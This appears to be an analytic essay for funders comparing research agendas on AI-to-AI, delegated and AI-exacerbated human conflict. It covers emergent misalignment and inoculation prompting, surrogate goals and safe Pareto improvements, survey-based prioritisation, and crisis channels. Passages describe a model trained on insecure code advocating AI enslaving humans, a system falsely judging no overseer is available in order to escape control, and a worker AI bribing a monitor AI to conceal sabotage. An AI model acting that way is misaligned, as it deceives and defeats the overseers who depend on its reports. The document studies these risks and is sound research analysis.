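Researchers can try to prevent conflict by changing an AI system's goals, how it bargains, the rules and infrastructure that agents share, or the choices of governments and commanders. Sorting research agendas by which of these they target is more reliable than sorting them by title, because titles often mention cooperation or conflict without naming the parties.

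### What AI systems want

One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two current research streams tries to keep malicious traits out of language models. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* defines a *persona* as a loose bundle of tendencies that go together. Models learn from text in which certain traits often appear together, so training that strengthens one trait may bring out others. The center's *Research* page describes a well-known case, called emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claiming that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

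One remedy is *inoculation prompting*. Developers add to the training examples an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once it was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Later work found that similar instructions can still bring out the unwanted trait. A rival that found the right wording might therefore be able to make a system spiteful again.

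The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also mentions unpublished experiments on whether training in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes a model spiteful elsewhere. Those experiments bear directly on AI-to-AI conflict. But the stream as a whole has moved away from conflict and now includes research on systems that might aim to cause suffering even without a rival, so a funder who cares only about conflict should not count the whole stream as conflict research.

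The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, asks in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* for ways to measure traits such as vengefulness and to find out what causes them. It notes that the same trait can help or hurt. For example, an agent that punishes broken promises gives others a reason to keep theirs, but one that punishes every accident will start feuds. The foundation also wants agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, because few people would deploy an agent that rivals could always cheat.

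### How AI systems bargain

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covered both preferences and bargaining. The center's overview of the work that followed lists five causes of conflict and argues that four of them could affect systems aligned with their principals, so the agenda was always partly about delegated conflict.

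AI systems that learn separately can fail to coordinate, even if each did well with its training partner. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Suppose two developers use the same training method, but one system learns to insist on Bach and the other on Stravinsky. When paired, the systems end up at different concerts. The researchers found that a method that cooperates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often fails in this way. Developers should therefore test systems against partners from other training runs, as well as against copies.

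The researchers also proposed *collaborative game specification*, in which agents agree on an explicit model of their dispute before they bargain. They might agree on how likely each is to win a fight and then calculate a settlement. But agents that share a model may still disagree about what is fair.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other current research stream studies *safe Pareto improvements*, which change how the parties bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. They don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The oldest example is the *surrogate goal*. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

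Suppose system B threatens to wreck a factory, worth 100 to system A, unless A pays 40. Carrying out the threat would cost B 20. A gives in three times out of four, and B carries out the threat when A refuses. On average, A loses 55, made up of 30 in payments and 25 in damage, and B gains 25 after subtracting the cost of carrying out the threat.

Now suppose that, before any threat arrives, A builds a successor that also hates anyone pressing a harmless button. The successor gives in to threats against the button three times out of four, just as A did for the factory. B loses 16 by pressing the button, instead of 20 by carrying out its threat against the factory, so B does slightly better by threatening the button, gaining 26 on average. When the successor refuses, B presses the button and the factory is unharmed. By A's original values, the average loss falls from 55 to 30.

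The successor has to treat threats against the button and threats against the factory alike. If it gave in less often over the button, B would go back to threatening the factory, and if it gave in more often, A would have made itself easier to exploit. A also has to care about the button before it decides how to respond to button threats. Otherwise it would have nothing to lose by always refusing, and B would ignore the button.

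### Simulating a war instead of fighting it

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives *simulated conflict* as another example. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and honour the result.

In the first section's example, a war over a prize of 100 is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. A trusted random draw with the same odds, 0.6 for A, works like the lottery described there. It raises the expected payoffs to 60 and 40 because neither side loses 20 by fighting.

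The two sides don't need to agree on the odds beforehand. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, they cannot agree on a split, but each expects 80 from a faithful simulation and only 60 from a war. One of them will be disappointed by the simulation, but the war would have disappointed it too.

A safe Pareto improvement may still leave a dangerous outcome. DiGiovanni imagines two systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Under their new arrangement, they keep these demands, but if talks fail, both try to seize control without using the device. The resulting struggle for power might still harm people living nearby.

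### What each side must verify

For simulated conflict to work, both sides must trust the simulation. If B can hide a weakness from it or feed it false figures, A will do worse than it would in a real war. Each side must also trust the other to accept defeat, since the loser of the draw would be tempted to fight anyway. To prevent this, a third party might have to hold the prize, or each side might have to hand control to a successor that cannot break the agreement.

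Verifying that the safety net has not led the other side to demand more is harder. In the earlier example of private information, A had to choose between demanding 65, which B would accept whatever its costs of war, and demanding 80, which B would refuse if its costs were low. If A thinks high and low costs are equally likely, it demands 65, because demanding 80 would bring only 60 on average.

Now suppose they agree to simulate any war, and B responds to demands exactly as before. If B refuses, A can now expect 60 instead of 40. Demanding 80 therefore brings A 70 on average, so A raises its demand to 80, and B's average share falls from 35 to 30. B would have been better off without the agreement, even though simulating a war always wastes less than fighting it.

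B should therefore join only if it can verify that A would have demanded the same if B had stayed out. DiGiovanni calls this condition *participation independence*. He also considers *foreknowledge independence*, under which A must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that B would stay out. For example, a system might demand 60 per cent whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. This system meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers have not settled which condition rivals would insist on.

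Both conditions concern what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose. A rival might test this by running the system's code in those circumstances, if it could be sure it had the right code. DiGiovanni wonders whether surrogate goals could make this easier, since a rival might then need to check only that the system's goals had changed.

Rivals might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fight over which to use. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé gives conditions that avoid this. Roughly, each agent accepts only fallback outcomes that are no better for its rival than the agent's own complete surrender. The rival then has nothing to gain by making talks fail. But the proof assumes that the agents make their commitments independently, and real rivals might rush to commit first. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument does not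 need this assumption, though he has not finished checking.

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but he worries that people or early systems will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because a system that wanted to escape human control would have a motive to decide that nobody was available. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already disregarded some of their instructions.

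The idea also needs better examples. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help. Without such a list, it is hard to tell how often two systems would be rational enough to use the method, transparent enough to trust it, and still unable to reach an ordinary settlement.

### Would it work for states?

Surrogate goals do not carry over well to human leaders, because a president cannot prove that he has come to care about something that did not matter to him before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think the necessary transparency is probably unattainable when people make decisions in their own minds, so they study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do.

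In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can send its navy to claim the disputed part or merely announce a claim. If both only announce, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, they fight and each loses 10. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects nearly 5 for itself. The best outcome is worth only 7 in total, so they cannot agree on a settlement.

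Instead, each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have already promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each pair of choices. The lotteries turn every original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. Joint control rises from 2 to 3.2, backing down rises from 0 to 2, and winning stays at 5. If both write "navy", they face an even chance of joint control or war, which is worth −4 instead of −10. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this outcome, but their formula gives −4.) The choices have the same strategic structure as before, so the countries should make them in the same way, and neither ends up worse off.

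The weakness is that the countries must sometimes go to war because of a lottery result, which few leaders would do. If both countries know that neither would go to war for that reason, writing "navy" becomes safe, and the paper game no longer resembles the original dispute. Courts or concern for reputation might hold firms to such promises, but nobody can enforce them on a nuclear power.

Payments are a gentler way to compensate the loser. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the paper game turns out. These additions made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable in randomly generated games, with payments between the parties helping most. Random games may not resemble real disputes, but states and firms already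 know how to pay compensation.

Another problem is that an accurate simulation of a war between states might require both sides to reveal where their submarines are. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, but a beaten champion's army could still attack. The method looks most useful in delegated conflict, where principals cannot open their own minds to inspection but may be able to let rivals inspect their agents.

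### Shared rules and infrastructure

Better bargaining methods are of little use if agents cannot identify one another, exchange reliable messages or hold anyone to a promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes much of this broader field and divides the abilities that agents need into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It considers cooperation among AI systems, between AI and people, and among people who use AI as a tool, so the field covers all three kinds of conflict to some extent.

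Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start from the survival of humanity. They are mainly concerned with *prepotent* AI, which could transform the world at least as much as humanity has and could not be stopped by people. They sort problems by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. The agenda is especially relevant to delegated conflict because a method that keeps one system loyal to one owner may fail when several owners with different aims share control of several systems.

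Hammond and colleagues organise their research directions around three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also identify seven contributing factors, including commitment problems, hidden information, selection pressures and weak security. They define conflict so broadly that a project under this heading could be about anything from restaurant bookings to war.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has widened its priorities. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave highest priority to understanding and measuring the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation. In 2026 the foundation joined a larger call for research on many agents working for different principals. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that most systems of agents still serve a single principal, but that this is beginning to change. Research on a single company's team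 of agents may reveal little about conflict, because those agents have no rival principals.

### Governments and commanders

Most research on preventing human conflict tries to influence governments. 80,000 Hours recommends work on the most dangerous relationships between countries, crisis management, policies such as sanctions and deterrence, and international and domestic control of weapons of mass destruction. Much of this would be worth doing even if AI made no further progress.

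*Crisis channels* let leaders explain accidents before their rivals retaliate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, an American U-2 pilot got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Both countries sent up fighters, and the American ones carried nuclear weapons. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. The two governments set up a direct hotline the following year. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 could serve a similar purpose if officials use it to report accidents with AI. But in a delegated conflict, leaders would also need a way to pause their agents, which would otherwise keep exchanging fire every minute while the leaders talked.

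*Limits on AI in nuclear command* would keep the decision to launch with people. They address delegated conflict most directly. They would also keep some of the worst weapons out of a misaligned system's reach, but they would not protect a president from bad advice or from a rival's deliberate attack.

*Verification* would let states check that rivals are keeping an agreement about AI, for example by monitoring how much computing power a data centre uses for training. This could reduce the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. A treaty inspector may only need to know that a training run is below an agreed size, but an AI system bargaining with another must know how the other would behave.

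*AI-assisted mediation* could help rivals find a settlement without revealing everything to each other. In the original bargaining example, A will accept no less than 40 and B no less than 20. If both tell a mediator the truth in confidence, it can suggest a settlement both would accept. But if A claims to need 55 and B claims to need 50, the mediator will wrongly conclude that no settlement is possible. An AI mediator might check some of their claims against military data, but it would not remove their incentive to exaggerate.

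The table rates how far each agenda addresses each kind of conflict.

| Agenda | What it tries to change | AI-to-AI conflict | Delegated conflict | AI-exacerbated human conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda | Preferences and bargaining | Yes: studies spite, threats and commitments | Yes: most of the causes also affect aligned agents | Hardly: human leaders are not its subject |
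| Its work on model personas | Preferences | Yes: discourages a wish to harm rivals | Partly: a loyal agent can still be vindictive | Hardly: might make advice calmer |
| Its work on safe Pareto improvements | Bargaining | Yes: makes failed talks less costly | Yes: if rivals can inspect the agents | Hardly: leaders can't prove their intentions |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | Bargaining and shared rules | Partly: helps only systems that want to cooperate | Yes: helps agents make and keep agreements | Partly: includes tools for human cooperation |
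| Cooperative AI Foundation's grants | Preferences and shared rules | Partly: includes spite and vengefulness | Yes: funds work on agents with different principals | Hardly: AI agents are the main subject |
| Critch and Krueger | Control over AI | Partly: covers interactions among several systems | Yes: covers many principals with many systems | Partly: covers races to develop AI |
| Hammond and colleagues | Shared rules and infrastructure | Yes: includes commitment problems and selection pressures | Yes: considers agents with rival principals | Partly: discusses military uses |
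| Work on great-power war | Government choices | No: escaped systems have no part in diplomacy | Partly: can settle the principals' quarrel | Yes: makes leaders less likely to fight |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Commanders' choices | Partly: keeps weapons out of AI systems' reach | Yes: keeps launch decisions with people | Partly: leaders can still choose war |
| Verification of AI agreements | Government choices and infrastructure | Partly: might help systems check each other's code | Partly: can expose banned uses of agents | Yes: reduces fear of secret projects |
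| Crisis channels | Government choices | No: the systems don't answer to either capital | Partly: leaders must be able to pause their agents | Yes: leaders can explain accidents |
| AI-assisted mediation | Government choices | Hardly: the systems would have to accept a mediator | Partly: principals can settle before agents act | Yes: can reveal acceptable settlements |

### Work that serves both, and the danger of collusion

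Verification research is the best candidate for helping with both AI-to-AI and human conflict. A tamper-resistant record of which program is running on which chips could help an inspector check a treaty, and it could also help one AI system confirm that another is not showing it false code. The two uses need different information but share hardware and cryptography. Better security would also help with both, since it would make weapons harder to steal and AI systems less able to escape.

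Some of the same abilities would let AI systems cooperate against people. Suppose a company uses one AI system, the monitor, to watch another, the worker. The worker can gain 10 by sabotaging a project if the monitor doesn't report it, and the monitor earns 2 for reporting it. The worker offers the monitor 5 to keep quiet. If the worker can't make a binding promise, the monitor has no reason to trust the offer and reports the sabotage. If it can, each system gets 5 and the company loses its project.

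Both systems prefer this bargain, but the company has no say in it. Safe Pareto improvements have the same limitation, because they guarantee gains only to the parties that bargain. DiGiovanni suggests that misaligned systems have no clear reason to sabotage research on safe Pareto improvements, since the research could benefit them too. That makes it easier to use AI assistants for the research, but successful research could also help systems whose goals people would want to defeat.

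Developers can reduce the danger by choosing carefully which abilities to encourage. Removing spite gives two systems fewer reasons to fight without giving them a new way to make secret deals. General tools for binding promises carry more risk, especially if overseers cannot see the promises. In a related project listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is studying how to measure AI systems' ability to coerce others, because some of what makes coercion possible also makes commitments credible.

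### Money and people

The clearest spending figures for research on AI-to-AI conflict come from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its *CLR Budget 2024* planned core spending of $2.9 million in a middle scenario and $3.7 million at most. This covered offices and events as well as all the research, some of which was not about conflict. The Center's executive director and his successor as head of research both left in 2025, so its present budget may be quite different. In its 2025 review, the Center sought another $400,000 for its 2026 plans.

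Safe Pareto improvements receive only a small part of this effort. Of the Center on Long-Term Risk's eight summer research fellows in 2026, six worked on model personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy. The Center describes progress on safe Pareto improvements as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity", and it ran an online course in August 2026 to find more researchers.

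Research on delegated conflict has recently attracted more money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. The call is worth up to $10 million, about three and a half times the Center's middle budget for 2024, but it covers multi-agent safety in general, so only part of the money will go to conflict. The funders say in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* that they expect markets to solve some of these problems and want to pay for research on the rest. For comparison, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 over 2021 to 2025 for the foundations of cooperative AI.

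Far more people work on human conflict than on conflict between AI systems. 80,000 Hours says thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities work on preventing war, and considers the problem much less neglected than some of its other priorities. But most of these people do not specialise in AI. If there were 3,000 of them and one in a hundred specialised in AI, only 30 people would cover nuclear command, verification and crisis channels. 80,000 Hours says that experts who understand both international politics and the risks of advanced AI are "sorely needed".

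A funder should compare specific projects rather than the number of people in each field. One more researcher on safe Pareto improvements would enlarge a tiny field, but might work for years on a method that no AI system ever uses. The field of great-power war is already large, but another specialist could fill one of its gaps by studying how AI might mislead an early-warning system.

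## Where do arguments for priority pass from one kind to the other?

A funder who compares two projects needs to estimate how likely each conflict is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the project could prevent. If one estimate is for a war between humans and another is for a fight between AI systems, the conclusion can be wrong even when each estimate is reasonable. Writers seldom mix the two on purpose, but phrases such as "AI conflict" and "cooperation failure" cover both kinds, so an argument can shift from one to the other even if every sentence in it is true.

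### From AI systems to people who use them, and back

In its 2020 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes research to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems. In the next sentence it defines these as failures among "TAI-enabled actors" (TAI is transformative AI). That includes a government with a powerful AI tool, which is not itself an AI system. The Center then adds that these failures may also occur among "human actors assisted by narrow-but-powerful AI tools".

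The Center takes the same step in the agenda's preface, where more depends on it. It suggests that threats by "powerful AI agents or AI-assisted humans" may cause more expected suffering than almost anything else, and points out that such threats have endangered civilisation before, above all in the Cold War. This history is direct evidence about humans with terrible weapons. It is only a loose analogy for AI systems that make threats of their own, since the leaders on both sides of the Cold War had cities and families to lose.

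The Center used wide wording partly because its main concern is suffering, and the victims of a threat suffer just as much whether a person or a machine carries it out. It also did not know what form advanced AI would take, so it discussed much of the subject in abstract terms. This wording becomes a problem when a reader has to decide what to fund. The Center ranks s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected s-risks, but the importance could belong mainly to one kind of conflict and the neglect mainly to the other. Much of the agenda's technical work, such as surrogate goals, would do little to help a president facing an AI-assisted dictator. Clifton and colleagues later separated the two kinds much more clearly by leaving out conflicts that human overseers order.

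Hammond and colleagues argue in the other direction, from AI agents to human wars. They write that the "most obvious and worrying instances of AI conflict" are in areas where human conflict is already a major concern, such as military affairs. Their examples are autonomous weapons, AI advisers and negotiators, and command systems that might escalate a crisis by accident. These range from human conflict made worse by AI to delegated conflict, and none involves a dispute of the AI systems' own.

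Some of these examples fit poorly with the scope Hammond and colleagues set, which excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with only one AI system. Two automated command systems that provoke each other clearly belong in that scope. But if a president's AI adviser persuades him to attack a country that has no AI, the danger should fall outside it, because only one system is involved.

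Hammond and colleagues also call the risks from many interacting agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They say this is because such systems are still rare and researchers have yet to make even a single advanced agent safe. These reasons help explain why few people study how AI agents bargain, but they don't apply to war between great powers, which thousands of people study. A reader who remembers the seriousness of the military examples and the neglect of multi-agent research could come to think that a single cause is as serious as war and as neglected as bargaining between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues do not claim this. They aim to catalogue the ways in which groups of agents can fail, and they do not rank those failures against other causes.

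### The survey of August 2020

A short exchange about an old survey shows the problem most clearly. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) sent questions to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause.

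Three of the five named scenarios concerned misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system takes over the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and people lose control to them. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The other two were "War" and "Misuse", and there was an option for anything else.

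"War" meant a war between humans, exacerbated by AI. The definition was rather strict. People's deliberate actions had to be the immediate cause, and the catastrophe had to be one that would not have happened without AI. A flash war that nobody chose would fit this definition badly. No scenario was specifically about conflict between AI systems. The scenario with many influence-seeking systems comes closest, but the disaster there is that humanity loses its influence, whether or not the systems fight each other.

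The median probability for each of the five named scenarios lay between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for other scenarios was 20 per cent. Despite the similar medians, the researchers disagreed widely. Every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one researcher, while 96 per cent of the researchers gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. These are the views of a small group more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they are unsuitable as current estimates.

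In March 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, used the survey's results to estimate the importance of different research fields, matching each scenario with a field that would make it less likely. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the survey, taken at face value, implied work on cooperation was only half as important as work on the hard problem of alignment. Work on easier, partial forms of alignment came out as important as work on the hard problem. He said he had made many assumptions and had considered only importance, not how much a researcher could achieve, and he asked whether the result made sense.

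Sam Clarke, one of the survey's organisers, doubted that it did. He replied that the researchers had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that there was "no 1-1 mapping" between fields and scenarios. Some kinds of improved cooperation, for instance, would probably make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. Clarke thought that "improving cooperation" was too abstract to compare with anything, and that comparing specific plans would be far more useful.

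Riché was not convinced, arguing that without better estimates from elsewhere, uncertainty was a reason to support several fields, not to throw out the survey's conclusion. He thought that the misalignment scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse. He agreed that comparing specific plans would be better, but high-level comparisons took so much less effort that they seemed worth making for now. He then asked whether technical alignment, AI governance, "Cooperative AI" and limits on misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance, but nobody in the thread answered him.

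Riché was right about uncertainty, since a funder has to choose even when the estimates are poor. But Clarke's point about mapping is more damaging than his one example suggests. Riché wrote "Cooperation" in his first comment and "Cooperative AI" in his last, and the second is the name of a field that mainly studies AI agents. The war in the survey is one that people deliberately fight. Most of the work that would prevent it is diplomacy, deterrence and arms control, which belongs under AI governance in Riché's own list. If the importance of cooperation came from the war scenario, then the argument uses the chance of a war between governments as a reason to study how AI agents bargain.

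The arithmetic is also uncertain, because the total for misalignment depends on how it is calculated. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 30 and 37.5 per cent, but the median of the researchers' own totals was 50 per cent. The two can differ because medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of the totals. A war scenario at 10 per cent is a third as likely as misalignment if misalignment is at 30 per cent, but only a fifth as likely if it is at 50.

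### Do newer figures help?

A larger and more recent survey separates more risks, but still doesn't divide them into human war and conflict between AI systems. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. The experts answered in three rounds, seeing a summary of everyone's answers before revising their own, and estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks an average 21.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and competition between AI developers or states 16.6 per cent. "Multi-agent risks" formed another category.

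The 21 per cent includes malware written by criminals and pathogens made by lone terrorists, as well as the autonomous weapons of states, so it is not the chance of an AI-exacerbated war. Multi-agent risks are also broader than AI-to-AI conflict, because they include collusion and failures that spread from one system to the next. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such broad groups may hide important distinctions, but they kept them because the experts were already rating each risk in several ways and finer divisions would have demanded too much of them.

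The experts were predicting a catastrophe that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody might qualify. Multiplying the 21 per cent by the harm of human extinction would combine the probability of one event with the harm of another. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

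The survey also does not give the share of harm that a single project could prevent. The experts thought that sensible, affordable precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 per cent. That drop reflects everything that governments and companies might reasonably do together, and each expert may have imagined a different set of precautions. The risks that started highest also had the most room to fall. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, and they warn against treating the drop as a clean measure of tractability.

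### What an argument can borrow

Probability and stakes are among the premises that people can apply to the wrong kind of conflict. The table gives an invented example of each, with a question that would expose the mistake.

| Borrowed premise | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Using the historical rate of great-power wars to support research on how AI systems bargain | How often would AI systems fight over aims of their own? |
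| Stakes | Using suffering on a cosmic scale to support a hotline between two capitals | How bad are the wars that the hotline might prevent? |
| Neglectedness | Using the shortage of researchers on AI bargaining to support another general study of deterrence | How many people already work on this particular question? |
| Evidence | Using wargames in which models launch nuclear weapons to show that escaped AI systems would fight each other | Did the models have aims of their own? |
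| Remedy | Offering human control of nuclear launches as an answer to conflict between escaped systems | Could the remedy reach the parties that are fighting? |

Readers can easily miss that a remedy is borrowed from the other kind of conflict, because the remedy itself may be excellent. Among their suggestions for avoiding conflict, Hammond and colleagues mention American legislation to require human oversight of nuclear decisions and international efforts to regulate or ban autonomous weapons. Both make sense for delegated conflict, but neither would restrain two systems that had escaped their owners' control.

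Estimates of neglectedness can be wrong in either direction. For example, many people work on preventing war but few of them specialise in AI, so human conflict worsened by AI can seem less neglected than it is.

### How much difference can it make?

Suppose researchers want money to study how AI systems bargain. They state in their proposal that "AI conflict" has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, would do 100 units of harm, and is 5 per cent preventable. Multiplying the three gives an expected benefit of 0.5 units.

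These numbers are all invented, but suppose each is true of one kind of conflict. The 10 per cent is the chance of a major human war made worse by AI. Such a war would do only 10 units of harm, and the research could prevent just 0.5 per cent of that, or 0.05 of a unit, perhaps by improving the negotiating tools that governments use. The 100 units is the harm from a fight between AI systems, which has only a 1 per cent chance of happening. The 5 per cent is the share of that harm the research could prevent, because the research is about how such systems bargain.

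| Estimate | Chance | Harm | Preventable share | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed premises | 10% | 100 | 5% | 0.5 |
| AI-exacerbated human conflict | 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| AI-to-AI conflict | 1% | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |

The two separate benefits add up to 0.055, so the proposal overstates the value of the research about ninefold and gives the wrong reason for funding it. In this example, human war is ten times as likely as a fight between AI systems, but it accounts for only an eleventh of the benefit. The case for the research would be almost as strong if the research did nothing to prevent human war.

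A ninefold error can easily change a decision. Suppose the same money would pay for three projects on crisis communication, each of which prevents 2 per cent of the harm from human war. Each is worth 10% × 10 × 2%, or 0.02, so together they are worth 0.06. They look like a poor use of money if the proposal is worth 0.5, but they are slightly better than the proposal at its true value of 0.055.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. A sceptic who multiplied the 1 per cent chance of a fight between AI systems by the 10 units of harm from a human war and the preventable share of 0.5 per cent would value the research at 0.0005, which is 110 times too low.

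### The case for broad categories

The most practical objection to strictly separating the two kinds of conflict is that nobody may study conflict that people delegate to AI. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), both AI safety researchers and military AI ethicists have underestimated the catastrophic risks from AI agents that armed forces use for cyberattacks. These two groups are the best placed to study such agents. But a specialist in misaligned AI may regard the agents as a military problem because they belong to rival states, and a specialist in human war may regard them as a problem for computer scientists because they choose their own tactics.

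Leaving out delegated conflict also understates the benefit of the research. In the example, suppose delegated conflict has a 3 per cent chance of happening, would do 20 units of harm, and is 3 per cent preventable through the same research. That adds 0.018, raising the total from 0.055 to 0.073. A funder who counted only the two clear-cut kinds would miss about a quarter of the benefit.

The two kinds of conflict can also share a cause. A race to build advanced AI could frighten one government into attacking another, and it could lead developers to release systems before testing how they treat rivals. A project that slowed the race would then reduce both dangers. But an argument for working on one kind doesn't carry over to the other just because both fit the same model. Commitment problems between governments and between AI systems, for example, often have separate causes, so fixing one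 would do nothing for the other.

Some remedies also work on both kinds of conflict, even where the causes differ. Secure hardware, for example, could serve both treaty inspectors and AI systems. Researchers who propose it can fairly claim both benefits if they estimate each one separately. Inspectors might be able to use the hardware within a few years, while its value to AI systems depends on whether they ever need to prove anything to each other.

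One kind of conflict could also set off the other. Governments at war might rush out AI systems without training them to compromise, and those systems might keep fighting after the governments had made peace. Conversely, two escaped AI systems might wreck a power grid while fighting over its electricity, and the government that lost the grid might blame a foreign enemy. Even success in reducing one kind could lead to the other. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems able to overcome human cooperation problems may bring more complex ones of their own, much as adults can stop children fighting but still fight among themselves.

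A funder can include such links in the calculation. Suppose one human war in twenty sets off a fight between AI systems that does a further 100 units of harm. A project on crisis communication that prevents 2 per cent of wars lowers the chance of war by 0.2 percentage points. This prevents 0.02 units of harm directly, as before. It also prevents 0.2% × 1/20 × 100, or 0.01 units, by stopping the fights that would follow. The link raises the project's value by half, which is a good reason to study the two kinds together. But the funder would double-count those later fights by also including them in the 10 units of harm from the war itself.

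### When is it legitimate to pool them?

Calculating the value of research for a broad category gives the right answer if every number describes the whole category. In the original example, the chance that one kind of conflict or the other happens is 11 per cent, assuming that they can't both happen. The average harm, weighted by how likely each kind is, is about 18 units, and the research could prevent 2.75 per cent of the total expected harm. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.055, the same as calculating each kind separately and adding the results. The original proposal was wrong because it combined the highest figure in each column as if all three described one event.

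To calculate those averages, the funder would first have to estimate each kind separately. Pooling saves work only when somebody can estimate the combined figure directly. An insurer can do this for house fires because it has records of thousands of them and doesn't need to know how each one began. Nobody has records like that for wars between AI systems, or for great-power wars in which both sides relied on advanced AI.

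Rough pooling may be good enough when a foundation only wants to know whether conflict involving AI deserves any of its attention. A ninefold error may not matter then, because the answer could be yes at either value. Riché's defence of low-effort, high-level comparisons is reasonable for that decision, but it is much weaker when the foundation has to choose between a grant for surrogate goals and a grant for a hotline. Those projects act on different parties, and a single score for "cooperation" would hide a difference the foundation needs to see.

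## Do the number of rivals and the speed of AI progress bear on both kinds?

Estimates of the likelihood of either kind of conflict usually depend on assumptions about how many rivals will hold power over advanced AI and how fast AI will improve. Both matter for human wars and for fights between AI systems, but not always in the same direction. Writers obscure this when they call a world "multipolar" without saying what they have counted.

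People who count rivals may be counting owners, the states or firms that have frontier AI (AI about as capable as any in the world). They may instead be counting independent principals, whose aims the AI serves, or AI systems with goals of their own.

The number of owners can be larger or smaller than the number of principals. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions that the US government has awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in that work four owners serve one principal. A single firm could also rent out agents to thousands of customers who are suing one another, in which case one owner would serve many principals.

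Governments may also miscount their rivals. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it. A government that thinks this way counts several competing American firms as one rival.

AI systems with goals of their own are the hardest to count, because running more programs does not necessarily add more goals. A million copies of an obedient assistant add no goals of their own. Two misaligned copies whose goal is to have a certain theorem proved, by either of them, share that goal. But if each copy's goal is to control as much computing power as possible itself, they are rivals, even though their code is identical.

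### Four worlds

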